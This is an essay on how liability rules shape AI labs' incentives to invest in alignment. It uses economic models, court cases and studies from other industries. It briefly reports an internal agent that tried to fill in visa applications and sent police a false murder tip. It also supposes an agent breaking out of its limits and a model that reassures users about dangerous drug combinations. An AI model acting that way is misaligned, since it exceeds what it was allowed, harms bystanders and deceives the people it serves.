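Liability can prevent injuries as well as compensate for them, because a lab that expects to pay for harm from its model's dangerous answers has a reason to prevent those answers. Much of that prevention is alignment, which means making an AI model reliably act as its developers and users intend and avoid harmful conduct. How much alignment work a liability rule encourages depends mostly on how much of the cost of the harm the lab bears.

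### One lab and the last euro spent on care

In the standard model, developed by the economist Steven Shavell, a company chooses how much to spend on care. Each extra euro lowers expected harm (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability), but by less than the euro before it. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes keeps spending until the last euro saves one euro in expected damages. Any further care would cost more than the harm it prevents, so this is also the best amount for society.

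Suppose a flaw in a lab's model could cause an accident costing 10 billion euros. Without alignment work the probability is 1% a year, so expected harm is 100 million euros a year. If the lab spends x million euros a year on alignment, expected harm falls to 100 / (1 + x) million. The lab's total cost, x + 100 / (1 + x), is lowest when x = 9, which leaves expected harm of 10 million. A tenth million would reduce expected harm by only about 0.9 million.

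Now suppose the lab pays for only a share s of the harm, because some victims never sue or can't prove their case. Its cost becomes x + 100s / (1 + x), which is lowest when 1 + x = 10√s.

| Share of harm the lab pays for | Lab spends (€ million) | Expected harm (€ million) | Total cost to society (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 14.1 | 20.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
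| 4% | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Limited assets have the same effect. A lab with 2.5 billion euros can't lose more than that, so for a 10-billion-euro accident it has the same incentive as if the law made it pay 25% of the harm. The two problems can also occur together. If victims can prove only half the harm, a rich lab spends 6.1 million euros on alignment, while a lab with 400 million euros, which stands to lose only 4% of the harm, spends 1 million.

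Shavell's result assumes that companies are rational and well informed and that courts work properly. Trout lists many reasons real companies differ, including financial distress and the hope of a government rescue.

In this example strict liability and negligence can both lead to the right amount of care. Under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to know that 9 million euros is the right amount to spend. If it does know, negligence is the better way to get that amount of care when victims claim too little. A lab that spends the 9 million owes nothing. If it spends less and pays for half the harm, its cheapest plan costs 13.2 million (6.1 million in care plus 7.1 million in expected damages). Spending less than 9 million is cheaper only when the lab's share of the harm falls below 25%. In 1986 Shavell made a similar point about companies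 with limited assets.

Nobody can tell a court how much a lab should invest in alignment. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, describe a negligence rule based on probabilities. If the risk of a failure was 5% and a careful company would have reduced it to 1%, the company pays four fifths of the harm, or 800,000 euros for a loss of 1 million. In theory, this rule produces as much care as strict liability. But the court has to know both percentages, so Buiten et al. prefer strict liability for rare failures that hurt many people at once.

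Strict liability also affects how much of an activity a company undertakes. The careful lab in the example still pays for the remaining 10 million of expected harm, so it will drop a product that earns less than the harm it causes. Under negligence it would keep selling that product. Buiten and colleagues warn that strict liability can discourage too much activity when much of a product's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Ramakrishnan makes the same objection to strict liability for AI.

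### Two companies that can both reduce the risk

The lab could make the symptom assistant safer by training its model better on medicines, and the software firm could do so by checking each answer against a list of dangerous drug combinations. Buiten and colleagues show that the best liability rule depends on whether one company's efforts can replace the other's or both are needed.

If one company's precautions can substitute for the other's, splitting the damages equally leads them to spend too little on precautions. A company that spends a euro bears the full cost but gets only half of the resulting reduction in damages. With the numbers above, the lab and the software firm together would spend 6.1 million euros instead of 9 million, the same amount as a single lab that pays for half the harm. It would be better to make the company that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost pay all the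 damages. If the court picks the wrong company, the two can in principle shift the cost by contract.

Labs' standard terms often shift liability away from the lab. If those terms capped liability at one year's fees, the lab would bear less than 7% of the patient's loss, even if its model caused all of it.

Sometimes preventing harm takes effort from both companies. The lab has to train the model to recognize that the two medicines are dangerous for people with kidney disease, and the software firm has to make sure the app includes the patient's kidney disease in what it sends to the model. Splitting the damages equally can then lead both to invest, provided each trusts the other. If the software firm suspects that the lab has skimped, its own spending looks wasted, and both may stop investing. One remedy is to make any company that can't prove it took care pay all the damages.

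Another remedy is to charge each company for the whole extra risk. Suppose an accident costs 1 million euros, and its probability is 3% if both companies are careful and 5% if either is not. If the court finds that the risk was 5%, each company pays two fifths of the cost, or 400,000 euros. A careless company then expects to pay 5% of 400,000, or 20,000 euros, which equals the extra expected harm (2% of 1 million). Together the companies pay 800,000, so the injured person still loses 200,000. Repeated tests of an AI model can estimate the 5%, but not the 3% that two careful companies would have achieved.

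A human may also check the model's answers. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled an expert, such as a doctor, who can pay to verify an AI system's recommendation, and a developer whose spending on accuracy nobody else can see. Making the expert liable gives them the right incentive to check, but only making the developer liable can get it to spend more on accuracy. They conclude that the expert should be liable only where checking is critical, and that the case for holding the developer liable grows stronger as the technology improves. Nobody checks the symptom assistant's answers before the patient reads them, so this argument favours holding the companies that made it liable.

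In the same model, experts who are better at checking can lead the developer to spend less on accuracy, because they will catch its mistakes further down the chain.

### How a rule for app makers can make the lab do less

The same thing can happen between a lab and an app maker. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a lab that builds a general-purpose AI model and an app maker that adapts it. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The lab first raises safety from zero to some level, and the app maker can then raise it further. The finished product earns revenue r for each unit of safety, and the two companies share that revenue. Each pays the square of the safety it added, multiplied by a constant (c0 for the lab and c1 for the app maker).

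If r = 2, the split is equal and c0 = c1 = 1, each company earns 1 for every unit of final safety, so its profit is the final safety minus the square of its own addition. Adding a changes a company's profit by a − a², which is greatest when a = 0.5. With no rule, each company adds 0.5, so final safety is 1.0 and each company's profit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Suppose a regulator now requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below its current 1.0, and puts that duty on the app maker alone. The lab can now earn more by adding nothing. The app maker then has to add the whole 0.9, at a cost of 0.81, but it still makes a profit of 0.09, so it stays in the market. The lab collects 0.9 at no cost, compared with the 0.75 it had before, and final safety falls to 0.9.

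| Rule | Lab adds | App maker adds | Final safety | Lab's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.9 on the app maker | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Floor of 1.2 on the app maker | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.55 on the lab | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.7475 | 0.80 |
| Floors of 0.55 on the lab and 1.1 on the final product | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.7975 | 0.7975 |

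With these numbers, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 on the app maker alone lowers safety. A strict floor of 1.2 raises it, but the lab does almost nothing and the app maker loses all its profit. Floors on both companies raise safety and leave both richer.

The companies could have made the same extra effort without a rule, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Each pays the full cost of what it adds but gets only half the revenue. Once the lab has added 0.55, the app maker earns slightly more by adding 0.5 (0.80) than by adding the 0.55 it promised (0.7975). The lab can foresee this, so it doesn't make the extra effort either. A rule that binds both companies removes the problem. In this example, floors of 1 on the lab and 2 on the final product would be best for the companies, giving each a profit of 1.

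The result holds beyond these numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak floor on the app maker alone lowers safety for every revenue split that gives both companies a share. In a fuller version, where the companies also invest in performance, this happens whenever the market would pay for some safety and some performance without a rule. It can't happen if only the lab faces a floor, or if the market wouldn't pay for any safety. The proofs cover one lab and one app maker and leave open how competition would change the result, though a lab whose customers can switch to a safer rival has less freedom to stop working on safety.

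The model is about safety standards, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that it doesn't establish whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. Applying it to damages is an inference that holds for only some liability rules. Under a standard, the lab stops working on safety because the app maker has to reach 0.9 whatever the lab does. If the app maker instead pays damages that fall by 1 for every unit of safety, it adds 1.0 rather than 0.5, no matter what the lab has done. The lab still adds 0.5, and final safety rises to 1.5, provided the damages don't put the app maker out of business. So strict liability for app makers alone wouldn't necessarily backfire, but it wouldn't give the lab any new reason to invest.

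Negligence mostly encourages a lab to meet a minimum standard of care. If courts hold only the app maker liable and accept any product that meets a fixed standard, the lab can leave the app maker to meet it. This is a theoretical reason to let injured people bring claims against labs, as the EU's product liability directive does for defective models.

### What lawsuits miss about alignment

One improvement to a model can serve every product built on it. Suppose 500 health apps use the lab's model, and a 5-million-euro training improvement would prevent 20,000 euros of harm a year at each of them. It would prevent 10 million euros of harm a year in total, twice its cost. No single app maker would pay for it, and the lab will do so only if it expects to bear at least half of that harm. The lab won't pay if app makers' insurers absorb most of the claims and the lab's contracts block recourse.

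Many failures also leave no victim who could sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. They add that harms such as election interference don't translate easily into an injury that a court can compensate. In Shavell's model, both problems reduce the share of the harm that the lab pays for. The usual economic remedy, which Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky defended in 1998, is to multiply the damages. If only a quarter of the harm leads to successful claims, awarding four times the loss would raise the lab's spending from 4 million back to 9 million euros. This works for stolen logins if someone can estimate how many victims never sue, but it doesn't help with kinds of harm that never lead to a claim.

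Courts deal only with the claims brought to them, and a lab can reduce claims without making its model much safer. Suppose the model approved the dangerous combination of medicines because training had taught it to reassure people. Blocking every question about those two medicines might take an engineer an afternoon, while training the habit out of the model might cost millions and take months. The patch would end the claims that the lab knows about, but the model would go on reassuring people about other medicines. The patch saves the lab money only because many of the later failures will never reach a court.

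Negligence liability can also discourage labs from investigating or documenting risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company may fear its own records will later prove it was careless. This would be especially harmful for alignment, since labs find most alignment faults by testing for them. Lawmakers could require such tests or treat them as evidence of care. Strict liability would remove much of the problem, because the injured person wouldn't have to show what the lab knew.

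Liability is least able to deter the largest harms. In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A lab with $131 billion, as much as Anthropic had when it filed to sell shares, could pay about 1% of that. In the numerical example, a lab that pays for 1% of the harm spends nothing on preventing it. Once a disaster is certain to bankrupt it, a lab has no financial reason to limit the deaths to one million rather than ten million.

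### Punitive damages for disasters nobody could pay for

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making labs pay for catastrophic risks before a disaster happens. It would do this through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually to punish a defendant. Courts would award them when an AI system did limited harm but the same conduct also risked a catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

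Suppose a lab gives an AI agent wide access to other companies' computers. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the agent causes $100 million of damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it causes a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion, but no court could collect $10 trillion from the lab afterwards. If the smaller accident happens, the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million in compensation. Before releasing the agent, the lab therefore expects to pay an extra $1 billion (a tenth of $10 billion), which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

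The method fails if small accidents are rare. If the chance of the $100 million accident were 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, more than almost any company could pay. Weil acknowledges on LawAI that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when warning shots are unlikely. The method also can't deal with a lab whose progress pushes its rivals to hurry, because no court could sensibly make that lab pay for what the rivals then do. A smaller lab might be unable to pay even $10 billion, so the version that Harvard College (2026) announced for a talk in February combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

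Another problem with the proposal is that a lab could save money with cheap patches that prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. Weil concedes that this is a real danger. He proposes awarding punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also make the disaster less likely, and basing the amount heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. An agent that broke out of its limits would probably qualify, but the symptom assistant's wrong answer about two medicines probably wouldn't, since a lab could correct it without changing anything that might lead to a catastrophe.

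The main practical objection is that somebody has to estimate the probability of the disaster. In the example, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would raise the award from $10 billion to $100 billion. Researchers disagree about such probabilities by factors much larger than ten, and jurors would have to choose between their estimates. American law is another obstacle, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and the award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. Courts in most EU countries don't award punitive damages.

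Van der Merwe and colleagues think that regulation should be the main way to make labs invest in alignment, with tort law filling the gaps. Lawsuits take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Judges sometimes limit damages they consider enormous. The companies most eager to release models may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of damages does little to slow a company that doesn't expect an accident. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the basic problem that labs create risks that fall mostly on other people. A regulator has to know which precautions work, whereas a lab that expects to pay damages can look for them itself. That is an advantage while nobody knows how to align a model reliably, but it depends on the lab believing that it will have to pay.

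Trout proposes that the lab alone should be liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and argues that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would probably not make labs more careful, only lead them to do less. Holding the lab alone liable suits disasters that arise from the model itself, which app makers can do little to prevent. It would suit the symptom assistant less well, because the software firm could have prevented the injury with a simple check.

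### Could contracts do most of the work?

The economic argument for Dean Ball's system of contracts, with its shield against tort claims, is strong. A lab and its customer both gain if the one who can prevent an accident more cheaply agrees to do it, and they know their business better than a judge does. In Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that many innovative industries, such as rocket launches and mobile phone networks, grew with limited exposure to lawsuits, and that court awards often resemble casino payouts.

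Contracts can only reward safety that the customer can see. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier of products that hurt bystanders. In that model, making the product's users liable was enough to give the manufacturer a reason to invest in safety, as long as users could afford to pay for the harm and could see how much the manufacturer had invested, because they would then pay more for a safer product. A software firm of 30 people can't see how well a lab has aligned its model, so it has little reason to pay extra for better work. Ball recognises part of this problem and would require labs to publish basic information about training, reliability, security and test results. Ball also hopes for an industry of independent evaluators, whose work could help customers reward safer labs through contracts as evaluations improve.

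People outside the contract are a harder problem. A reader who replied to Ball's essay observed that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what the law would award without a contract. Leaving the loss with the bystander is also inefficient, since the developer could have paid for more safety and the bystander couldn't. In the reader's view, high legal costs don't justify relying on contracts, because they hurt the injured person more than the company. Suppose customers suffer a quarter of the harm in the numerical example and bystanders suffer the rest. If the contracts covered only customers and the shield blocked everyone else's claims, the lab would spend 4 million euros on alignment instead of 9 million. Any payments to bystanders under the contracts would raise the 4 million.

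Ball also suggests a compromise that would protect companies from lawsuits if they follow agreed best practices. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this weakens the incentive to do more than those practices require and could freeze safety methods while the field is still young. In the numerical example, a lab protected from lawsuits once it spends 4 million euros on alignment would spend only that much, even if 9 million were the right amount.

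Ball concedes that contracts probably wouldn't cover catastrophes, and says that managers tend to avoid thinking about such risks. Within a supply chain, though, contracts could set the two safety floors in Laufer and colleagues' example without a regulator. A lab and an app maker could agree to meet the floors, with a penalty for missing them, if each could check the other's work. Sharing revenue doesn't achieve this, because each company still waits for the other to pay for safety.

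## What does the evidence show about liability and safety investment?

No published study measures whether the threat of lawsuits changes how much an AI lab spends on alignment. The nearest evidence comes from older industries where a ruling, a statute or a wave of lawsuits suddenly changed who had to pay for harm. Economists compare affected companies with similar unaffected ones before and after the change. If the two groups followed similar trends until the change and then diverged, the change is the likely cause, provided nothing else affected only one group.

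### The supplier of five cents' worth of plastic

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants until its product began to break apart inside patients. It went bankrupt in June 1990, and the patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek about five cents' worth of raw polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 suits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

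DuPont then refused to sell to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers left the market too. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded indemnities and proof of insurance.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how the lawsuits affected implant patenting. The US patent office sorts medical devices into about 2,700 narrow categories. Galasso and Luo used a text search to find the categories made up mostly of implants, and compared them with the rest from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products had failed. After 1990, the non-implant categories averaged 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had averaged 0.52 fewer than the others before 1990, so without the lawsuits they should have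 averaged about 1.54. They actually averaged about 0.98, which is 36% lower.

Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in the number of implant operations, which makes it less likely that the fall came from patients losing confidence in implants. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the US.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It lets a supplier of raw materials get out of a lawsuit early if the material wasn't defective and the supplier took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting returned to its previous level relative to patenting of other devices within four or five years. This recovery is weaker evidence of liability's effect than the earlier fall in patenting, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered stronger indemnities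 by then.

This suggests that a lab would withdraw from risky customers. Galasso and Luo explain why with a simple model. Customers' valuations of the material are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the supplier's production cost is zero. The supplier's most profitable price is then halfway between 1 and the liability it expects from each sale.

| Expected liability per sale | Supplier's best price | Share of customers who buy | Supplier's profit |
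|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 1 or more | None | 0% | 0 |

If the supplier's other markets are 99 times as large as this one, it loses only 1% of its profit by leaving. Expected liability includes the cost of defending cases that the supplier wins, which was the only liability cost DuPont faced.

The software firm in the symptom-assistant case pays the lab 40,000 euros a year. If the lab expects claims and legal fees from the firm's patients to cost it 6,000 euros a year, it can raise the price. If the lab expects them to cost 60,000, refusing the customer is easier. Google has already gone some way in this direction by banning medical advice in its Gemini API terms.

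Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' markets and curtail open-source AI. If the lab sold the symptom assistant itself, the patient would at least be dealing with a company that can pay compensation. But the 30-person firm would lose its business, and the public would lose anything the firm might have invented.

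Labs differ from DuPont in two ways that make a full retreat less likely. Implant makers bought a negligible share of the polymers sold, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to enter health care. DuPont also could have done little to make its polymer safer for jaw implants, but a lab can train its model to stop approving dangerous combinations of medicines instead of leaving.

The implant study also measures inventions, not injuries. Some of the devices that were never invented might have hurt people, and Galasso and Luo don't claim to know how many. Their rough estimate of the loss, at least $4.1 billion a year, doesn't fully account for the benefits of fewer failures. They found no effect on the suppliers' own research, even at DuPont.

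Lawsuits against the maker of the finished product seem to have different effects. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* finds that suits over medical devices led to fewer new products of the same kind, but companies didn't patent less and appear to have developed safer devices.

### Parent companies and polluted ground

American law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, which costs an average of about $43 million for the worst sites. A subsidiary that owns a polluting plant may not have that much money. Whether the government could collect from the parent company used to depend on where the plant was. In some parts of the country, courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Elsewhere, a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States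 v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, which reduced the risk of liability for parents in the regions that had used them.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in regions where parent companies gained liability protection with plants in other regions from 1994 to 2003, using the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. It compared plants belonging to the same parent, and plants emitting the same chemical. Toxic releases to the ground rose by 5–9% in the protected regions relative to the others. Plants with no parent company showed no such rise, which makes a local boom or a change in public attitudes an unlikely explanation.

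The plants had done less to prevent pollution, and they hadn't produced more or hired more people. Changes to the production process that cut waste, such as modifying equipment, became 15–17% less common. These changes were rare to begin with, appearing in about 5 of every 100 yearly reports on a chemical, so the drop was a little under one percentage point. Improvements to record-keeping and similar practices were about as common as before.

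The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. Subsidiaries in the affected regions also became about a quarter more likely to have a high-risk credit score. Their parents may have been leaving them with less money, though the greater risk of clean-up bills could also have worsened their credit scores.

This is the best evidence that a lab would take more care if it had to pay. It concerns prevention directly, and the companies could have prevented the harm. They took less care after the ruling, even though it didn't make the pollution legal or free. It only made it less likely that a rich company would pay when a poor one couldn't. A lab that put its health products into a thinly funded subsidiary would have much the same incentive to take less care.

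The comparison is weaker for a lab that only sells API access. A parent company appoints its subsidiary's directors and approves its budget, while the lab can't order the software firm to test anything, though it can change its own model or refuse to supply the firm. Engineers know how to keep solvents out of the soil, but a lab that wants a well-aligned model may not know which safety measures to invest in. The data are also limited, because plants report their own emissions and the study records whether a plant took a preventive step but not how much it spent.

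The bonds that Texas required of oil and gas producers had a similar effect on groundwater. Akey and Appel also cite earlier research linking strict liability to fewer environmental accidents.

### Old aircraft whose makers nobody could sue

Between 1978 and 1994, yearly sales of small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 to 928, while lawsuits against their makers multiplied. Aircraft last for decades, so a company could face a suit over a plane it had built in the 1940s. Cessna and Beech stopped making small aircraft, citing liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 then barred product liability claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old.

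The makers came back soon afterwards, which supports the implant study's lesson about withdrawal. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed 20,000 aircraft, sampled from the federal register, from 1982 to 2003. More surprisingly, its preferred estimate is that planes no longer covered by their makers' liability became about 11% less likely to have an accident in a given year, with the chance falling from about 0.74% to 0.66%.

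Most of these planes lost their liability cover on the day the law took effect, but those that lost it later, when they turned 18, showed almost the same drop in accidents. A check that treated the law as if Congress had passed it in 1987 found no drop. The narrowest test compared planes aged 17 with planes aged 19 and found a drop of about 15%, but it included so few accidents that the result could have been chance. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok, gives the published paper's estimate as 13.6%.

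A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the change must have come from the owners and pilots. Once they could no longer sue the maker, they retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. They also took more precautions when they flew, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans. Tabarrok attributes most of the improvement to owners and pilots flying less and flying differently.

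The accident figures hold the maker's care constant, so they don't show whether liability would make a lab more careful or lead it to withdraw. They do support part of the labs' case against paying for their customers' mistakes, as do studies of joint and several liability reform, which found fewer accidental deaths in states that restricted the rule. A software firm that can't pass its losses to the lab has more reason to check its assistant's answers.

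Pilots have a reason to take care because they are in the plane when it crashes. The software firm has less reason, because its patients are the ones who suffer kidney failure and it has little money to lose. Patients could take more care if they knew they couldn't sue the lab, but most don't know a lab is involved.

Liability seems to make a company more careful when that company can prevent the harm it pays for. Parent companies could make their plants cleaner, and they did less of this once the law protected them from liability. DuPont could do little except leave the market. An AI lab resembles the parent companies when its base model makes the mistake, so liability should lead it to improve the model. The lab is closer to DuPont's position if the software firm introduced the mistake in a way the lab couldn't detect.

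### What chatbot companies changed

Chatbot companies have changed their products since families began to sue them, but only some of these changes alter the model itself.

| Date | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI gave under-18s a separate model with stricter limits, especially on romantic content | Model |
| December 2024 | Character.AI began blocking more of the messages that teenagers send and receive | Filter |
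| August 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5, which it said handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o | Model |
| September 2025 | OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT | Account settings |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, with advice from more than 170 clinicians | Model |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reissued its usage policies, with a ban on tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved | Terms of use |
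| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s and began checking ages | Access and age checks |

Only the model changes are alignment work in the ordinary sense. The age checks may have protected more children than any of the model changes, since a 14-year-old who can't open the chat can't come to depend on it. But they leave the model unchanged for adults and for other companies that build on it. The change to the usage policies did even less, since OpenAI said that ChatGPT would go on answering health questions as before. Companies can also use their terms of use as a defence. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company argued that he had broken its terms.

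The timing fits the idea that lawsuits forced these changes. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, and two Texas families sued the company days before it announced its separate model for teenagers. The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and OpenAI launched parental controls a month later.

But both companies also faced other pressures at the time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from them about their chatbots' effects on children. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Two senators also introduced a bill to ban them for minors, the day before Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat. The company mentioned news reports and regulators' questions. GPT-5 came out almost three weeks before the Raines sued, so their suit can't have caused that improvement, although OpenAI had already seen what happened to Character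 Technologies.

Meta is a partial example of what a similar company did without an injury suit over its chatbot. In August 2025, after Reuters reported on its internal rules for its chatbots, Meta said it would train them not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers. Bad publicity and a Senate inquiry seem to have been enough to prompt the announcement, although Meta was also fighting many suits over social media.

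Changes to a model may not last. Character Technologies later switched to open-weight models, and any training it had given its old model for teenagers does not carry over automatically. The company had to weigh the threat of damages against the risk of running out of cash, and it went bankrupt anyway.

### What the labs say about liability

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois on liability for catastrophes, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI's preferred bill would limit liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Companies seldom ask for limits on liability that they expect to cost them nothing, so OpenAI's support suggests that it takes the exposure seriously. That support doesn't show whether the exposure would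 have led OpenAI to spend more on safer models or on lawyers and insurance.

OpenAI has been more willing to accept regulation. In September it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). None of these measures would compensate an injured person. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for autonomous cyberattacks, but it wouldn't cover wrong answers about medicines. In October he said that the world has to accept some bad uses of AI but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). Society could accept that such harms will happen and still make the companies pay for them.

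Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the US government would not be the labs' "liability shield", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026).

Anthropic has warned investors that its insurance may not cover a catastrophe. The warning doesn't show that Anthropic spends more on alignment, because disclosing a risk protects the company whether or not it does anything about the risk.

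Liability may also affect how openly labs discuss their failures. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to press for less candour, since claimants can use honest warnings as evidence. So far the evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reports that the company told the governments months after the incidents, which it had apparently found only recently in old logs. A company that followed only its litigation lawyers' advice might not have searched those logs. California, however, alleges that OpenAI had made public only some of the incidents it admitted to investigators.

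### Why nobody has measured alignment spending

OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One reported by Tech Newsday. American law requires companies to report lobbying, but no law requires them to report what they spend on alignment. Companies would also struggle to agree on what to count, since training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

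The closest thing to a study of safety budgets dates from 1993. In it, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. The finding is a correlation among companies in the 1980s, and research spending includes far more than safety.

The methods used to study implants and polluted ground would also be hard to apply to AI labs. Akey and Appel could compare thousands of plants under two legal rules, but there are only a few frontier labs, and each sells much the same model everywhere. The EU's new product liability rules will apply to all of these labs from 9 December 2026. If a lab improves its model in response, American users will get the improvement too, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

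Selling one product everywhere can also weaken the effect of a local law. Galasso and Luo describe a 2018 study in which Eric Helland and colleagues examined American states that shifted liability from doctors to drug companies. If a drug company must charge the same price everywhere, greater liability in one small state barely changes the price, but the state's doctors have less to fear and prescribe more. Similarly, if a small state moved liability from deployers to labs, deployers such as clinics might become less careful while the model stayed the same.

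Researchers could measure how models behave instead of how much labs spend on safety. They could test versions of a model from before and after a lawsuit, both on the subject of the suit and on dangers nobody had sued over. If, after a suit about suicide, dangerous answers about suicide became much rarer but those about medicines didn't, the lab probably fixed the specific problem it was sued over. If both became rarer, the lab might have improved the model more generally, although newer models tend to improve anyway.

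OpenAI published figures for the first half of this comparison, estimating that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory answers by 65–80% in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. But the company chose the tests and compared the model with its own earlier versions. To repeat the work and add the questions about medicines, an outside researcher would need access to versions that OpenAI may already have retired.
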